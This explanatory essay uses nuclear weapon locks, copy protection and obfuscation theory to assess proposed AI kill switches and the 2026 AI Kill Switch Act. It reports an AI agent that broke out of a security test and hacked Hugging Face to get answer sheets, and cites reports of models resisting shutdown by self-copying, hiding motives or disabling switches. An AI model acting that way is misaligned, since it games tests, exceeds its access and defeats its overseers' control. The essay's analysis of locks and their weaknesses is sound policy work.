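# Self-disabling mechanisms in weapons, copy protection and software as evidence for AI kill switches

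## What a self-disabling mechanism is, and what is proposed for AI

A self-disabling mechanism is a part of a device or program that stops it from working when some condition arises or an authorisation is missing. The idea is old. Some nuclear weapons have coded locks, payment terminals erase their secret keys when someone opens the case, and much commercial software will not start without a valid licence. A kill switch is a self-disabling mechanism triggered by someone other than the holder, as when the owner of a stolen phone locks it from another phone.

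In 2026 several members of the US Congress tried to require kill switches for artificial intelligence. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) defines an AI kill switch as a mechanism to shut down or disable AI systems that malfunction or act on their own in unsafe, dangerous or illegal ways. That definition covers several engineering mechanisms that have little in common.

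### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, the AI developer OpenAI had disclosed a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent had gone rogue during a security test and set off a hack that compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. The news site Semafor reported that the models were trying to get the answer sheets for the test.

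The bill applies only to very large systems and companies. In the draft of 13 July that Lieu posted on his website, a system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial offerings are exempt. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), would revise these definitions every year.

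A covered company would have to keep the technical ability to stop inference (running a trained model to produce answers), cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut down the whole system. The agency would also have to consider asking for gentler steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving whatever depends on it to an earlier version. It would have to weigh the risk that such a step disrupts critical infrastructure.

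The power to order a shutdown belongs to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary can use it only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The draft lists these incidents:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
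- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights

So the Secretary could not act on a forecast of danger alone, but could act before anyone died, because concealment and sabotage count as grounds for action even when they do no damage.

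On receiving an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and its operating records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied, which DHS then checks. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the order stays in force in the meantime. DHS has five days to answer, and if it doesn't, the request counts as refused. After that the company can go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Fines can reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. For a company just over the revenue threshold, 25 days of fines at the higher rate could equal everything it earned from the system in the previous year.

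The bill's text does not settle whether it would cover the breach that prompted it. An incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate trials of a system's weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Lawyers could argue that the breach still counts, because the draft defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and an agent that has broken into another company's servers has left that environment.

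As of late November 2026 the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants it passed in the lame-duck session, the weeks before the new Congress takes over in January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found that in the autumn senators of both parties expected no AI bill to move.

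John Kennedy's Senate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, would have left the decision to use the kill switch to the companies, not the government, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Rand Paul blocked it. Paul feared that an open-ended mandate would cover search engines and medical software.

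Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, makes the more basic objection that AI systems do not yet seize computers and become impossible to shut down. In remarks to NBC News that Giella quotes, he says lawmakers should require monitoring instead. If he is right, the switch in H.R. 9917 solves a problem that operators do not have. But his argument concerns a model running on its operator's own machines and does not address a copy running on somebody else's.

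### One stolen copy

Operators can shut off the models they host, as the developer Anthropic did in June 2026. The Commerce Department had put export controls on two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month and the models came back. The shutdown worked, but it was also a false trigger, meaning one that disables access for legitimate users, because it cut off every American customer even though the order didn't target them.

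Anthropic switched off a service, not the model itself, which is a file. During training, a computer adjusts a huge set of numbers, called the model weights, until the calculations that use them give good answers. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, about the capacity of a cheap external drive. Copying the file costs almost nothing, even though developing the model may have cost more than $100 million.

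Suppose intruders break into a developer's network and copy the weights to their own machines in another country. Security engineers call this unauthorised copying of data out of a system exfiltration. The developer discovers the theft and uses every ability that H.R. 9917 would require. It stops inference, closes all accounts and shuts the system down. Its customers lose access to the model, but the intruders can still run their copy because those actions affect only the developer's servers.

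The bill's legal provisions would not stop the intruders either. They sell no hosted service and do not have $500 million in revenue, so they are not a covered company, and there would be nobody to fine $20 million a day. The order to preserve the weights is useful to investigators, but it applies to the developer's copy. A model could also copy itself elsewhere, and that copy would be as far out of reach as a stolen one. Semafor notes that AI models can resist a shutdown by copying themselves across the internet, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and that they have already been caught trying all three.

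The bill is still useful for a model that misbehaves on its developer's own computers, where an operator's switch is the right tool. In August Congressman Ted Lieu argued for it by citing unauthorised hacking by "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves (*‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The switch still depends on the operator's willingness to use it, and the German broadcaster DW counts this reliance on profit-driven companies among the bill's limits.

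Two other proposals go by the name of kill switch, and both aim at the copy that got away.

One proposal puts the switch in the chip. The specialised processors that run large models would stop computing, or slow drastically, unless they held a current permit from the manufacturer or a government. Stolen model weights would remain intact, but the thieves would have trouble finding a machine to run them on. The difficulty would depend on how many chips without the mechanism already exist.

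The other proposal puts the switch in the weights. The developer stores them in a form that works only on authorised hardware, or that becomes useless once it leaves its intended location. The intruders could then not use the stolen weights, however many chips they owned. This proposal comes closest to what most people imagine when they hear that a stolen model could be "disabled", and it is the one that H.R. 9917 does not provide for.

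### Keys and signatures

Both of these proposals rest on two tools from cryptography.

Encryption scrambles data according to a rule that depends on a secret number, the key. A computer with the key can reverse the scrambling at once, but the only general way to break a good cipher without it is to guess. A key of 128 binary digits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a trillion of them every second would need some ten billion billion years to try them all. Attackers therefore usually look for the key instead, or for a moment when the data is unscrambled. Model weights have to be unscrambled while the model is running, because a processor needs usable numbers to calculate with. Encryption therefore protects the weights only as well as the place where they and the key are held during that time is protected.

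A digital signature instead proves where a message came from. The signer uses a private key, which they keep secret, to produce a signature for a particular message. Anyone can then check the signature with a mathematically related public key. The check fails if even one character of the message has been changed, and knowing the public key does not help anyone forge a signature.

Public-key signatures suit a chip that needs permission to run. The manufacturer stores the public key in the chip and keeps the private key to itself. The chip uses the public key to check the signature on each permit, so an attacker who reads everything stored in the chip still cannot forge one. Each permit also needs a date or serial number, since otherwise the holder could reuse it indefinitely. The weak point is that the check takes place inside a machine the attacker owns, and an attacker who can make the chip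 skip the check doesn't need a permit.

### Four parts of a mechanism

Any self-disabling mechanism, whether in a nuclear weapon or a video game, has four parts: what is locked, what triggers it, who has the authority to lock or unlock, and what happens after an ordinary fault such as a dead battery, a lost code or a broken connection. The three AI proposals differ on all four.

| | Operator stops a hosted model | Chip needs a permit | Weights tied to hardware |
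|---|---|---|---|
| What is locked | The developer's service | The processor | The file of weights |
| What trips it | A decision by the operator, or a government order | A missing or expired permit | The wrong machine, or no key |
| Who holds the authority | The company; under H.R. 9917 also the Secretary of Homeland Security | Whoever signs the permits | Whoever controls the keys |
| What happens on failure | The model keeps running | The chip stops, including for honest owners | Authorised users lose the model; if the key leaks, thieves gain it |

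The entries on failure describe the usual designs, but a designer could choose differently. A chip could keep computing when it loses contact with the permit server, which would help its owners but also anyone who cut the connection on purpose. Designers can also choose whether a shutdown is permanent. H.R. 9917 requires the company to preserve the weights, so a mistaken shutdown wastes time and money but doesn't destroy the model. If a mechanism erases what it protects, a mistaken activation can't be undone.

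Much depends on what the device does when it receives no signal. A lock keeps the device off until someone enters the right code, after which it may stay unlocked. A device controlled by a remote shutdown command runs until it receives that command. This works poorly against a thief, because a device with no network connection never receives the command.

A dead man's switch shuts a device down unless fresh authorisation keeps arriving. The name comes from railways, where a train brakes if the driver lets go of a handle. A thief who cuts the device's connection therefore triggers the shutdown, but an honest user's broken connection has the same effect. If each permit lasts 30 days, a thief can use the device for at most 30 days after renewals stop, and a legitimate owner can keep using it through an outage of at most 30 days. A shorter permit limits the thief more but also gives legitimate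 users less time to restore a connection, so with a one-day permit, a hospital or power company would have only a day.

### Accidents and adversaries

Engineers use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against people who mean to cause harm. They require different evidence. If a component fails by chance once in a thousand uses, two such components that fail independently will fail together about once in a million, and a test laboratory can check these figures. An adversary, however, looks for the weakest point and can exploit it every time once he has found it. If all copies of a device are alike, the same method works on all of them, which is called a class break. A long record of reliable service is therefore good evidence of safety but weak evidence of security, unless capable people were trying to break the device throughout that time.

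H.R. 9917 covers both accidents and adversaries. If a fault in an AI system causes $100 million of damage, that is an accident. A system that conceals its actions from a monitor or interferes with its own shutdown has to be treated as an adversary, whatever one thinks is going on inside it. A thief with a stolen copy is an ordinary human adversary, who has physical possession of the equipment and as much time as he likes.

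The word "tripwire" is also ambiguous. In lock engineering, it means the condition that triggers the disabling, such as an opened case, a wrong code or a wrong location. In discussions of AI companies' safety policies, it often means a capability threshold at which the company has promised to add safeguards or pause, such as the point where a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon. When a model crosses such a threshold, people read the test results and decide what to do, and nothing switches off automatically. The record of automatic locks therefore has little bearing on these thresholds.

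For the mechanisms this evidence does bear on, the first question is who held the device. A lock on a weapon in a guarded bunker faces a different test from a lock on a games console in a teenager's bedroom, and stolen weights are much more like the console. The second question is what defeated the lock, since a stolen code, a design flaw and a careless employee call for different remedies. The third is how long the defeat took, because a stolen model loses much of its value as newer ones appear, and a year's delay might be nearly as good as a permanent lock. The fourth is how much the attackers had to spend, which for AI has to be compared with the $100 million or more that a thief saves by not developing a model. The last is how the mechanism affected legitimate users, such as the Anthropic customers who lost access to two models in June 2026 because the company could not tell them apart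 from the people it had to exclude.

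## What theory says about a lock in the user's hands

Computer scientists worked out general arguments about locks on machines that the attacker owns long before anyone proposed locking AI models or chips. These arguments don't depend on the details of any particular device, so they also apply to designs that nobody has built yet, but they prove less than people often think.

### Using a secret in plain view

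Suppose a thief has physical possession of a computer that holds encrypted model weights and their key, and the computer must decrypt the weights to run the model. Suppose also that he can open the case, change the software, attach instruments and try again as often as he likes, and that a well-placed instrument can read anything that a part of the machine can read. Then he can in principle get the weights out.

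Every defence denies one of these premises. A developer who offers only a hosted service never lets the user have the machine. A maker of tamper-resistant chips accepts that the user has it, but tries to make it very expensive to place an instrument where it can read the secret. The argument doesn't rule out this defence, because it doesn't consider what an attack would cost. The most ambitious defence uses mathematics to write a program that doesn't reveal the secret even to a user who can watch the program use it.

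Cryptographers call this obfuscation. Software companies have scrambled their code for decades, often to stop customers from modifying games. In *Obfuscation* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, compares this scrambling to the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, and notes that attackers regularly break the scrambling. Researchers wanted a method they could prove secure.

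Barak, Goldreich and colleagues showed in 2001 that the most natural version of program obfuscation cannot exist. The full version of their paper, *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010), defines an obfuscator as a tool that turns a program into another with the same behaviour. The new program has to be a "virtual black box", meaning that whatever anyone can efficiently compute from its code, they could also compute just by sending it inputs and reading the outputs. A thief with an AI model's file would then learn no more about the weights than a customer who types questions into a website.

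The proof constructs programs that scrambling cannot protect. A simplified version has two programs that share two long random numbers, *a* and *b*. The first, the vault, outputs *b* if its input is *a* and zero otherwise. The second, the tester, takes a program as input, runs it on *a*, and outputs 1 if the result is *b*. Somebody who can only send inputs to the vault will almost never guess *a*, so the vault seems to always output zero. But somebody who has the vault's code, however scrambled, can give it to the tester and get a 1, because the scrambled code still behaves like the original. Barak and colleagues then combine the two programs into one, designed so that anyone with a scrambled copy can recover its entire original source code.

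So no single method can turn every program into a virtual black box. This is true even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time, the obfuscated program can make occasional mistakes, or it has to hide only one bit of information. Restricting the method to simple programs helps little, because the counterexample fits into a shallow circuit of threshold gates if some widely believed assumptions hold, such as that factoring large numbers is hard. A threshold gate switches on when enough of its inputs are on. Artificial neurons work in a similar way, so a neural network's simple layered form does not by itself exempt it from the theorem.

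But the theorem doesn't rule out a method that works for some useful class of programs, or one that meets a weaker definition of hiding. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and nobody has shown that a trained language model is a program of that sort. The theorem also doesn't cover the use of hardware to protect software, which Oded Goldreich and Rafail Ostrovsky had already studied.

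### Indistinguishability obfuscation and its price

The weaker definition that caught on is indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. Take two programs of the same size that give the same output for every input, and obfuscate one of them. The method is secure if nobody with realistic computing power can tell which one was obfuscated. Even this weaker guarantee can protect a key in a program, provided that an equivalent program of the same size exists without the key. If the obfuscated code revealed the key, it would also reveal which program it came from, and iO rules that out.

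For years, every proposed construction relied on a mathematical assumption its inventors had made up for the purpose, and other researchers broke several of these. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) gave the first construction that needs only long-studied assumptions. They proved that iO exists if four such assumptions hold, all of which cryptographers had introduced for other purposes.

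It is also extremely slow. Buterin estimates that the running time of such schemes is above the tenth power of the security parameter, a number that measures how hard the scheme is to break. The parameter is usually 100 or more, and 100 to the tenth power is 10²⁰. In a sequel, *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), he writes that a proper estimate is longer than the lifetime of the universe.

*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) replaces one of the slowest steps with matrix multiplications and estimates that this step now runs at least 2¹¹⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁵) times faster. The step now takes less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the total running time, but the rest is still far too slow. The scheme also needs a new assumption, which researchers have had little time to try to break.

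The podcast newsletter *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?* reports that obfuscating a circuit with four input bits can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file, or about three gigabytes for each of the sixteen possible inputs. PSE's *Machina iO*, a roadmap from the Ethereum Foundation group that runs the project, set a goal of 64 input bits for the third quarter of 2026. Sixty-four bits is eight characters of text, and people routinely give language models thousands of words.

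A third line of work does not rely on proofs. *Obfuscation (Part III)* (Buterin, 2026) describes a method that adds junk to a circuit and repeatedly swaps small pieces for equivalent ones until the original logic is unrecognizable. People trust ordinary ciphers because they have survived decades of attack, and the method's inventors hope to earn that trust faster by having AI do much of the attacking. Buterin calls this a "wild and risky bet". Similar methods for hiding quantum circuits have already faced attacks that use machine learning, according to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues, 2026).

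Even if obfuscation took little compute, it would not fully lock model weights, because an obfuscated program can still be copied. A thief couldn't read the weights, but he could run the model. The developer might build a check into the obfuscated program so that it answers only when it gets a signed permit. But if the permit expires on a certain date, the program has to get the date from the thief's computer, and he can change the clock. If the permit covers a thousand questions, he can restore an earlier copy of the program whose counter is at zero. To prevent both workarounds, the developer would have to sign every question separately, and an honest customer would need a connection for each one, as with a hosted service.

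Quantum physics could in theory prevent copying. Muraleedharan and colleagues work on signing keys made from a quantum state. Nobody can duplicate the state, and using the key destroys it. But the security of most such schemes depends on indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), and the team built its circuits without iO because the overhead was too large. Model weights are ordinary data, so the physics would protect only the key.

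All of this mathematics rests on problems that nobody has yet solved efficiently, and AI is now good at solving problems. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat and did not publish the details. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who was briefed and advises people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Many digital signatures use one or the other. If a manufacturer had built such a signature check permanently into a million chips, anyone who could break the signature scheme could forge permits for all of them, and no software update could fix the chips.

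Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, takes a calmer view. She won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She discusses a separate result that Anthropic published on 30 November, a quantum attack on certain lattice schemes, which are a leading replacement for RSA. The attack would need astronomical resources to threaten systems in use, and it does not improve the best attacks by ordinary computers. She concludes that designers should choose larger safety margins and be ready to replace a scheme. This is good advice for websites, but replacing a scheme is hard once a chip has left the factory.

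### Why one copy is enough

The next argument needs no advanced mathematics. In 2002 four engineers at Microsoft considered what happens to a protected film or song after a single user defeats the protection. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, start from three assumptions:

- some fraction of users will get any widely distributed work in a form that they can copy
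- users will copy it if they can and if it interests them
- fast connections link the users to one another

The "darknet" is the resulting network of copying. Suppose a million people buy a film and only one in 100,000 is able and willing to extract it. On average, ten buyers will succeed, and the chance that none will is about one in 22,000. Once one of them shares the film, the locks on the other copies protect very little, even if they would have held forever, because the other buyers can download it.

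Biddle and colleagues describe a class break as "break once, break everywhere". A manufacturer can guard against this by giving every player its own key, so that opening one player doesn't help with the next. This protects films less than it seems to, because an attacker needs to open only one player to release the film itself.

The engineers limited their argument to goods sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous users, and set aside military and industrial secrets. Stolen model weights may have only one holder, and a government that has stolen a rival's model may prefer to keep it to itself. The law can also weaken the assumption about connections. Courts forced the music-sharing service Napster to police its central index, and the service shrank, although Biddle and colleagues expected sharing to continue in smaller circles of friends.

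But a thief doesn't need a darknet to profit from an unlocked model. Once he has the unlocked weights, he can send a one-terabyte file to another of his own data centres in a little over two hours on a one-gigabit connection. The darknet argument would apply in full if a developer shipped locked weights to thousands of customers to run on their own premises.

A chip that needs a permit is in a better position than a protected film. Biddle and colleagues thought it easier to bind a program to one machine than to protect a film, because the program only has to resist alteration, while a film player also has to hide a key. They added that attackers had broken every software copy protection deployed by then, and later sections update that record. A chip also has an advantage over both programs and films because it can't be downloaded.

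### Goods that attackers must unlock one at a time

Suppose, for illustration, that finding a way round a chip's lock costs $50 million, and that applying it to each chip costs another $5,000 in labour and equipment. For *n* chips, the cost per chip is $50 million divided by *n*, plus $5,000.

| Chips unlocked | Total cost | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $50.05 million | $5,005,000 |
| 1,000 | $55 million | $55,000 |
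| 10,000 | $100 million | $10,000 |
| 100,000 | $550 million | $5,500 |

An attacker who had spent the same $50 million extracting a file could have made 10,000 or ten million copies for almost nothing more, but the cost per chip never falls below $5,000.

Suppose a buyer would pay $30,000 more for an unlocked chip than for a locked one. The attacker then earns $25,000 per chip after the cost of unlocking it, and recovers the initial cost of the attack after 2,000 chips. If the designers double that initial cost to $100 million, the attacker needs 4,000 chips, which would deter only a small operation. If they instead raise the cost of unlocking each chip from $5,000 to $30,000, the attacker loses money at any scale. Designers who want to stop large-scale smuggling should therefore care more about making each chip laborious to unlock than about raising the initial cost.

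By contrast, the cost per chip hardly affects a thief who wants to run a single stolen model. If each chip has 100 gigabytes of memory, ten can hold a one-terabyte model. He pays $50.05 million, nearly all of it for the initial research. He may avoid this expense if he can find ten chips made before the lock existed.

The advantage of hardware also disappears if the attack needs only software. An attacker who finds a flaw that lets a short program switch off the permit check can publish the program, after which unlocking each chip takes only a few minutes. Although the chip is a physical object, its lock then fails in the same way as a film's copy protection.

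### Always and never

A lock can also fail by stopping a legitimate user. Designers of nuclear weapons call their two requirements "always" and "never", meaning that the weapon must always work when the proper authority orders it and never work otherwise. These requirements conflict in any mechanism that has to judge whether a situation is legitimate. A sensor that reacts to the slightest movement of a chip's casing will catch more intruders, but more technicians will also set it off by bumping into the rack.

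Small rates of false triggers add up in large systems. Suppose a lock wrongly stops a chip with a probability of one in 10,000 per day. The owner of a single chip would see this about once in 27 years and might never notice the problem. A job that needs 10,000 chips at once runs through a full day without a stop only if every one of them behaves, and if the faults are independent, the probability is

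(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37.

So the job gets through the day without a stop about 37 per cent of the time. Training a large model is this kind of job, because the chips constantly exchange results and one stopped chip can hold up the rest. For a 90 per cent chance of running 30 days without a stop, the job would need a false-trigger rate of about one in 2.8 million per chip per day, or one per chip in roughly 7,800 years.

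The harm from a false trigger depends on what the trigger does. Operators of large computing jobs save their progress regularly. If false triggers stopped a job once a day on average, and each stop lost 15 minutes of work, the operators would lose about 1 per cent of their computing time, which is annoying but tolerable. If each trigger instead permanently disabled a $30,000 chip, they would lose about 365 chips a year, worth about $11 million. A mechanism that destroys what it protects therefore needs a far lower rate of false triggers than one that only pauses it.

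The calculation also assumes that each chip fails independently, but a permit server that breaks down stops all its chips together. If that happened on one day in 10,000, each chip would have the same average rate of false triggers as before, yet the job would run undisturbed on 99.99 per cent of days. On the remaining day, every customer who depended on that server would be stopped at once, and a hospital's system might stop along with the training job.

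False triggers also affect how people treat the real ones. Suppose thieves tamper with 100 of a million chips in a year, and the lock catches all 100. With a false-trigger rate of one in 10,000 per chip per day, the lock would also stop honest users about 36,500 times that year, so fewer than three triggers in a thousand would be genuine. Support staff would soon assume that every locked chip had locked by mistake, and customers would demand a quick override, which a thief could also get by calling support.

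Better engineering can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose a chip has three sensors, each with a false-trigger rate of one in 10,000 per day and a 10 per cent chance of missing an intrusion, and it locks only when at least two of them agree. If the sensors err independently, the false-trigger rate falls to about three in 100 million per day, and the chance of missing an intrusion falls to 2.8 per cent. The 10,000-chip job would then run without a false trigger on 99.97 per cent of days. Accidental false triggers may well be independent, but an intruder who has learned to fool one sensor can fool two more of the same type, so the reduction in false triggers is much more dependable than the reduction in missed intrusions.

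None of these arguments shows how long a particular lock will hold. An engineer can calculate from the length of a cipher's key how long guessing it would take, but has no such number for a chip's casing or for the chance that a programmer left a flaw in the code that checks permits. The assumption that some fraction of users will succeed is as consistent with success in two weeks as in ten years.

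They also leave open who the opponent is. The hypothetical lock that costs $50 million to defeat would keep out a criminal group with $10 million to spend, but a government might pay the sum without much debate. People can find out whether a real lock costs $50 million or $500 to defeat only by attacking it or by looking at what happened when others did.

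## Declassified records: coded locks on nuclear weapons

The United States began fitting coded locks to its nuclear weapons in the early 1960s. Such a lock, called a permissive action link (PAL), is meant to keep anyone from arming the weapon without the right code. The government still keeps secret how the modern locks work, but it has released many papers from the first years in which officials wrote frankly about what the locks could not do.

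### One soldier with a rifle

In late 1960 members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional body that oversaw nuclear weapons, toured NATO bases in Europe. Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went with them as scientific adviser. Allied aircraft stood on the runways carrying American bombs, ready to leave within five minutes. American law required the United States to keep possession of those bombs. Agnew told the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project in 2005 that at one base it did so with a single soldier, eighteen or nineteen years old, who had a rifle. Agnew asked him what he would do if the four pilots got into their aircraft. In one published version, the soldier replies that he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew tells him to shoot the bomb.

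Agnew was recalling events from 45 years earlier, but a transcript from the time supports his main point. In a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), its chairman, Chet Holifield, told General Lyman Lemnitzer that the United States had "just a token custody" of these weapons. Holifield worried about espionage, sabotage and a colonels' revolt. Gunmen had recently fired on French President Charles de Gaulle's car, and Holifield wondered aloud who might take over France if the next attempt succeeded.

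The lock grew out of a safety switch invented at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons. The switch closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses, so a stray current could not arm a weapon. According to Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, Agnew saw that the switch could also control who used the weapon. He and a Sandia engineer, Don Cotter, built a prototype and demonstrated it to the Joint Committee. The prototype didn't work, and green lights came on where Agnew had planned to announce red ones. He changed his commentary to match the lights and told nobody about the failure.

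The armed services opposed the locks. Officers told Agnew that a lock showed a lack of trust and asked what would happen if the code never arrived. He answered that they weren't supposed to go without an order anyway, so waiting for a code was no different from waiting for the order. The Joint Chiefs of Staff saw no need for change. John Pender, a State Department official who read their paper in July 1961, came away with the feeling that units in the field would use their weapons when they saw fit, without waiting for the president. OpEd News (2020) reprints an archivist's summary of his memo. Pender also had doubts about the lock because it could not stop anyone from seizing a weapon, but he conceded that it would probably remove the main motive for doing so.

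One Air Force general, John Stevenson, liked the lock because it let him spread his weapons out, making them harder for an enemy to destroy, instead of keeping them together under guard. The White House reasoned similarly. President Kennedy and his national security adviser stopped sending weapons to allied forces until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified papers. By 1 May 1962 Kennedy had decided to resume, as officials explained to the committee's senior members in the *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962). So besides making weapons safer, the locks made officials willing to put them in places where they would otherwise have hesitated to. AI developers who trusted a lock on their model weights might likewise send the weights to more data centres.

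### Wiesner's four objectives

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out the choices in a memorandum of 29 May 1962, which the president attached to his order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). Wiesner listed four things that a lock might achieve, each technically harder than the one before:

- keep a single deranged person from using a weapon
- meet the legal and political requirements of American control
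- stop American or allied troops from using a weapon without authority during a crisis or a battle
- make a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that has seized it by force

He thought existing measures already dealt, at least in part, with the deranged individual, and that the available locks would "certainly" deter unauthorised use by troops. But he thought no lock could fully protect a seized weapon "without further development which would assure the self-destruction of the weapons" if someone tried to bypass the lock. A thief with a copy of an AI model is in the same position as a foreign power that has seized a weapon.

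Wiesner then gave the president five options, which differed in how many weapons they covered.

| Weapons with locks | Completed by | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy, and bombs on allied aircraft normally on alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| All weapons assigned to allied forces, except British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
| The same, with the British systems | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
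| All of these, plus weapons of US forces committed to NATO, except US systems in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| The same, with US systems in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

The widest option would have cost roughly $250 million in today's money. More than half of that would have paid for locks on weapons that American forces held themselves. Wiesner called the cost relatively small and said the president could decide on policy grounds alone.

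The money would pay for several kinds of device. Most bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would have an electromechanical lock with a numerical code. Some bombs could not be fitted with one quickly, so they would get an ordinary mechanical combination lock as a stopgap. For these bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, soldiers would keep a part needed for arming in a safe that destroyed its contents if someone forced it open. The plan included no device for the Davy Crockett, a missile so small that a lock was hard to fit. Troops might also carry this missile close to the front, where an enemy could most easily capture it.

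Kennedy chose the widest option on 6 June 1962. He also ordered urgent research into more advanced locks, and the following March the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the programme ahead of other defence work. Holifield's committee, which had pressed for the locks, thought Kennedy had gone too far. It wanted them on weapons in allied hands but saw no reason to risk the delays they might cause on American ships.

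In *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* (1962), Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, reported on a visit to the laboratories. He wrote that Sandia's early lock would guard against deliberate misuse but not against tampering, and that it would add a delay of two to four hours for an intruder who knew how to take a warhead apart. On a base with troops nearby, that might be long enough for them to retake the weapon, but the same delay would be useless for model weights on a server in another country, where nobody would be coming to retrieve them.

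Taylor found that another laboratory, Livermore, was designing a lock that would also resist tampering. Its scientists were planning for an ally who seized a weapon, a thief who stole a complete one, and a saboteur who wanted to fire or ruin one. They needed several more years, and they could build the lock only into new weapons. Chip makers could likewise add an off-switch only to new chips, not to those customers already own.

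### What if the code doesn't come?

Lemnitzer, who was about to take command of NATO's forces, presented the military's case to the Joint Committee. He accepted that the locks had a purpose in some places. But he expected communications to be "tenuous" in a nuclear war, and warned that American troops might be unable to use their weapons if an explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the codes. He said "we can be disarmed in effect" by a device that engineers had rushed. He was defending the designers' "always" requirement. Holifield did not dismiss the problem, and his committee had found a base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the supreme commander in Paris.

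Wiesner answered that commanders could hold the codes at any level, and that in an emergency headquarters could release them to the American officer who guarded the weapon. The weapon would then be exactly as ready as it had been without a lock, but also exactly as exposed, which defeated much of the lock's purpose. With the same hardware, protection against a rebellious unit depended on who held the codes at the time.

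The batteries and chargers for the early locks were also unreliable, Stevens writes, and Sandia sent engineers to Europe to help crews work around the faults. Many officers believed that civilians had forced the hardware on them and that it made their weapons less dependable. Stevens still met people who resented it decades later.

### How the locks changed

Published histories describe the later locks in outline. The earliest were three-digit combination locks. Four-digit versions followed, which let two people each hold half the code. According to most accounts, the first electromechanical type, Category A, also used four digits. Crews entered them with a portable plug-in device. The code for Category B, which was used on bombs, could be entered from the cockpit. By Category D, codes had six digits and each lock accepted several, so one message could unlock a whole group of weapons and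 another could be used for training. Category F uses twelve digits.

A longer code only delays someone who can keep guessing. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so a person trying one every ten seconds would get through them all in about 28 hours. Six digits would take about 116 days. Some later locks disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. If a six-digit lock allows ten attempts (the real number is secret), a guesser has a one in 100,000 chance, however much time they have. But anyone who can reach the keypad can then disable the weapon by entering wrong codes, deliberately or by mistake.

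The designers worried more about someone bypassing the lock than about someone guessing the code. They realised early that an intruder might wire past a lock attached to the outside of the weapon's circuits, so they buried it deep enough inside that an intruder would have to take the weapon apart to reach it. Later they enclosed the lock, or the whole weapon, in a protective skin. If someone breaks through the skin, the weapon damages itself so badly that it cannot detonate until a factory has rebuilt it. This is close to what Wiesner had said a seized weapon would need.

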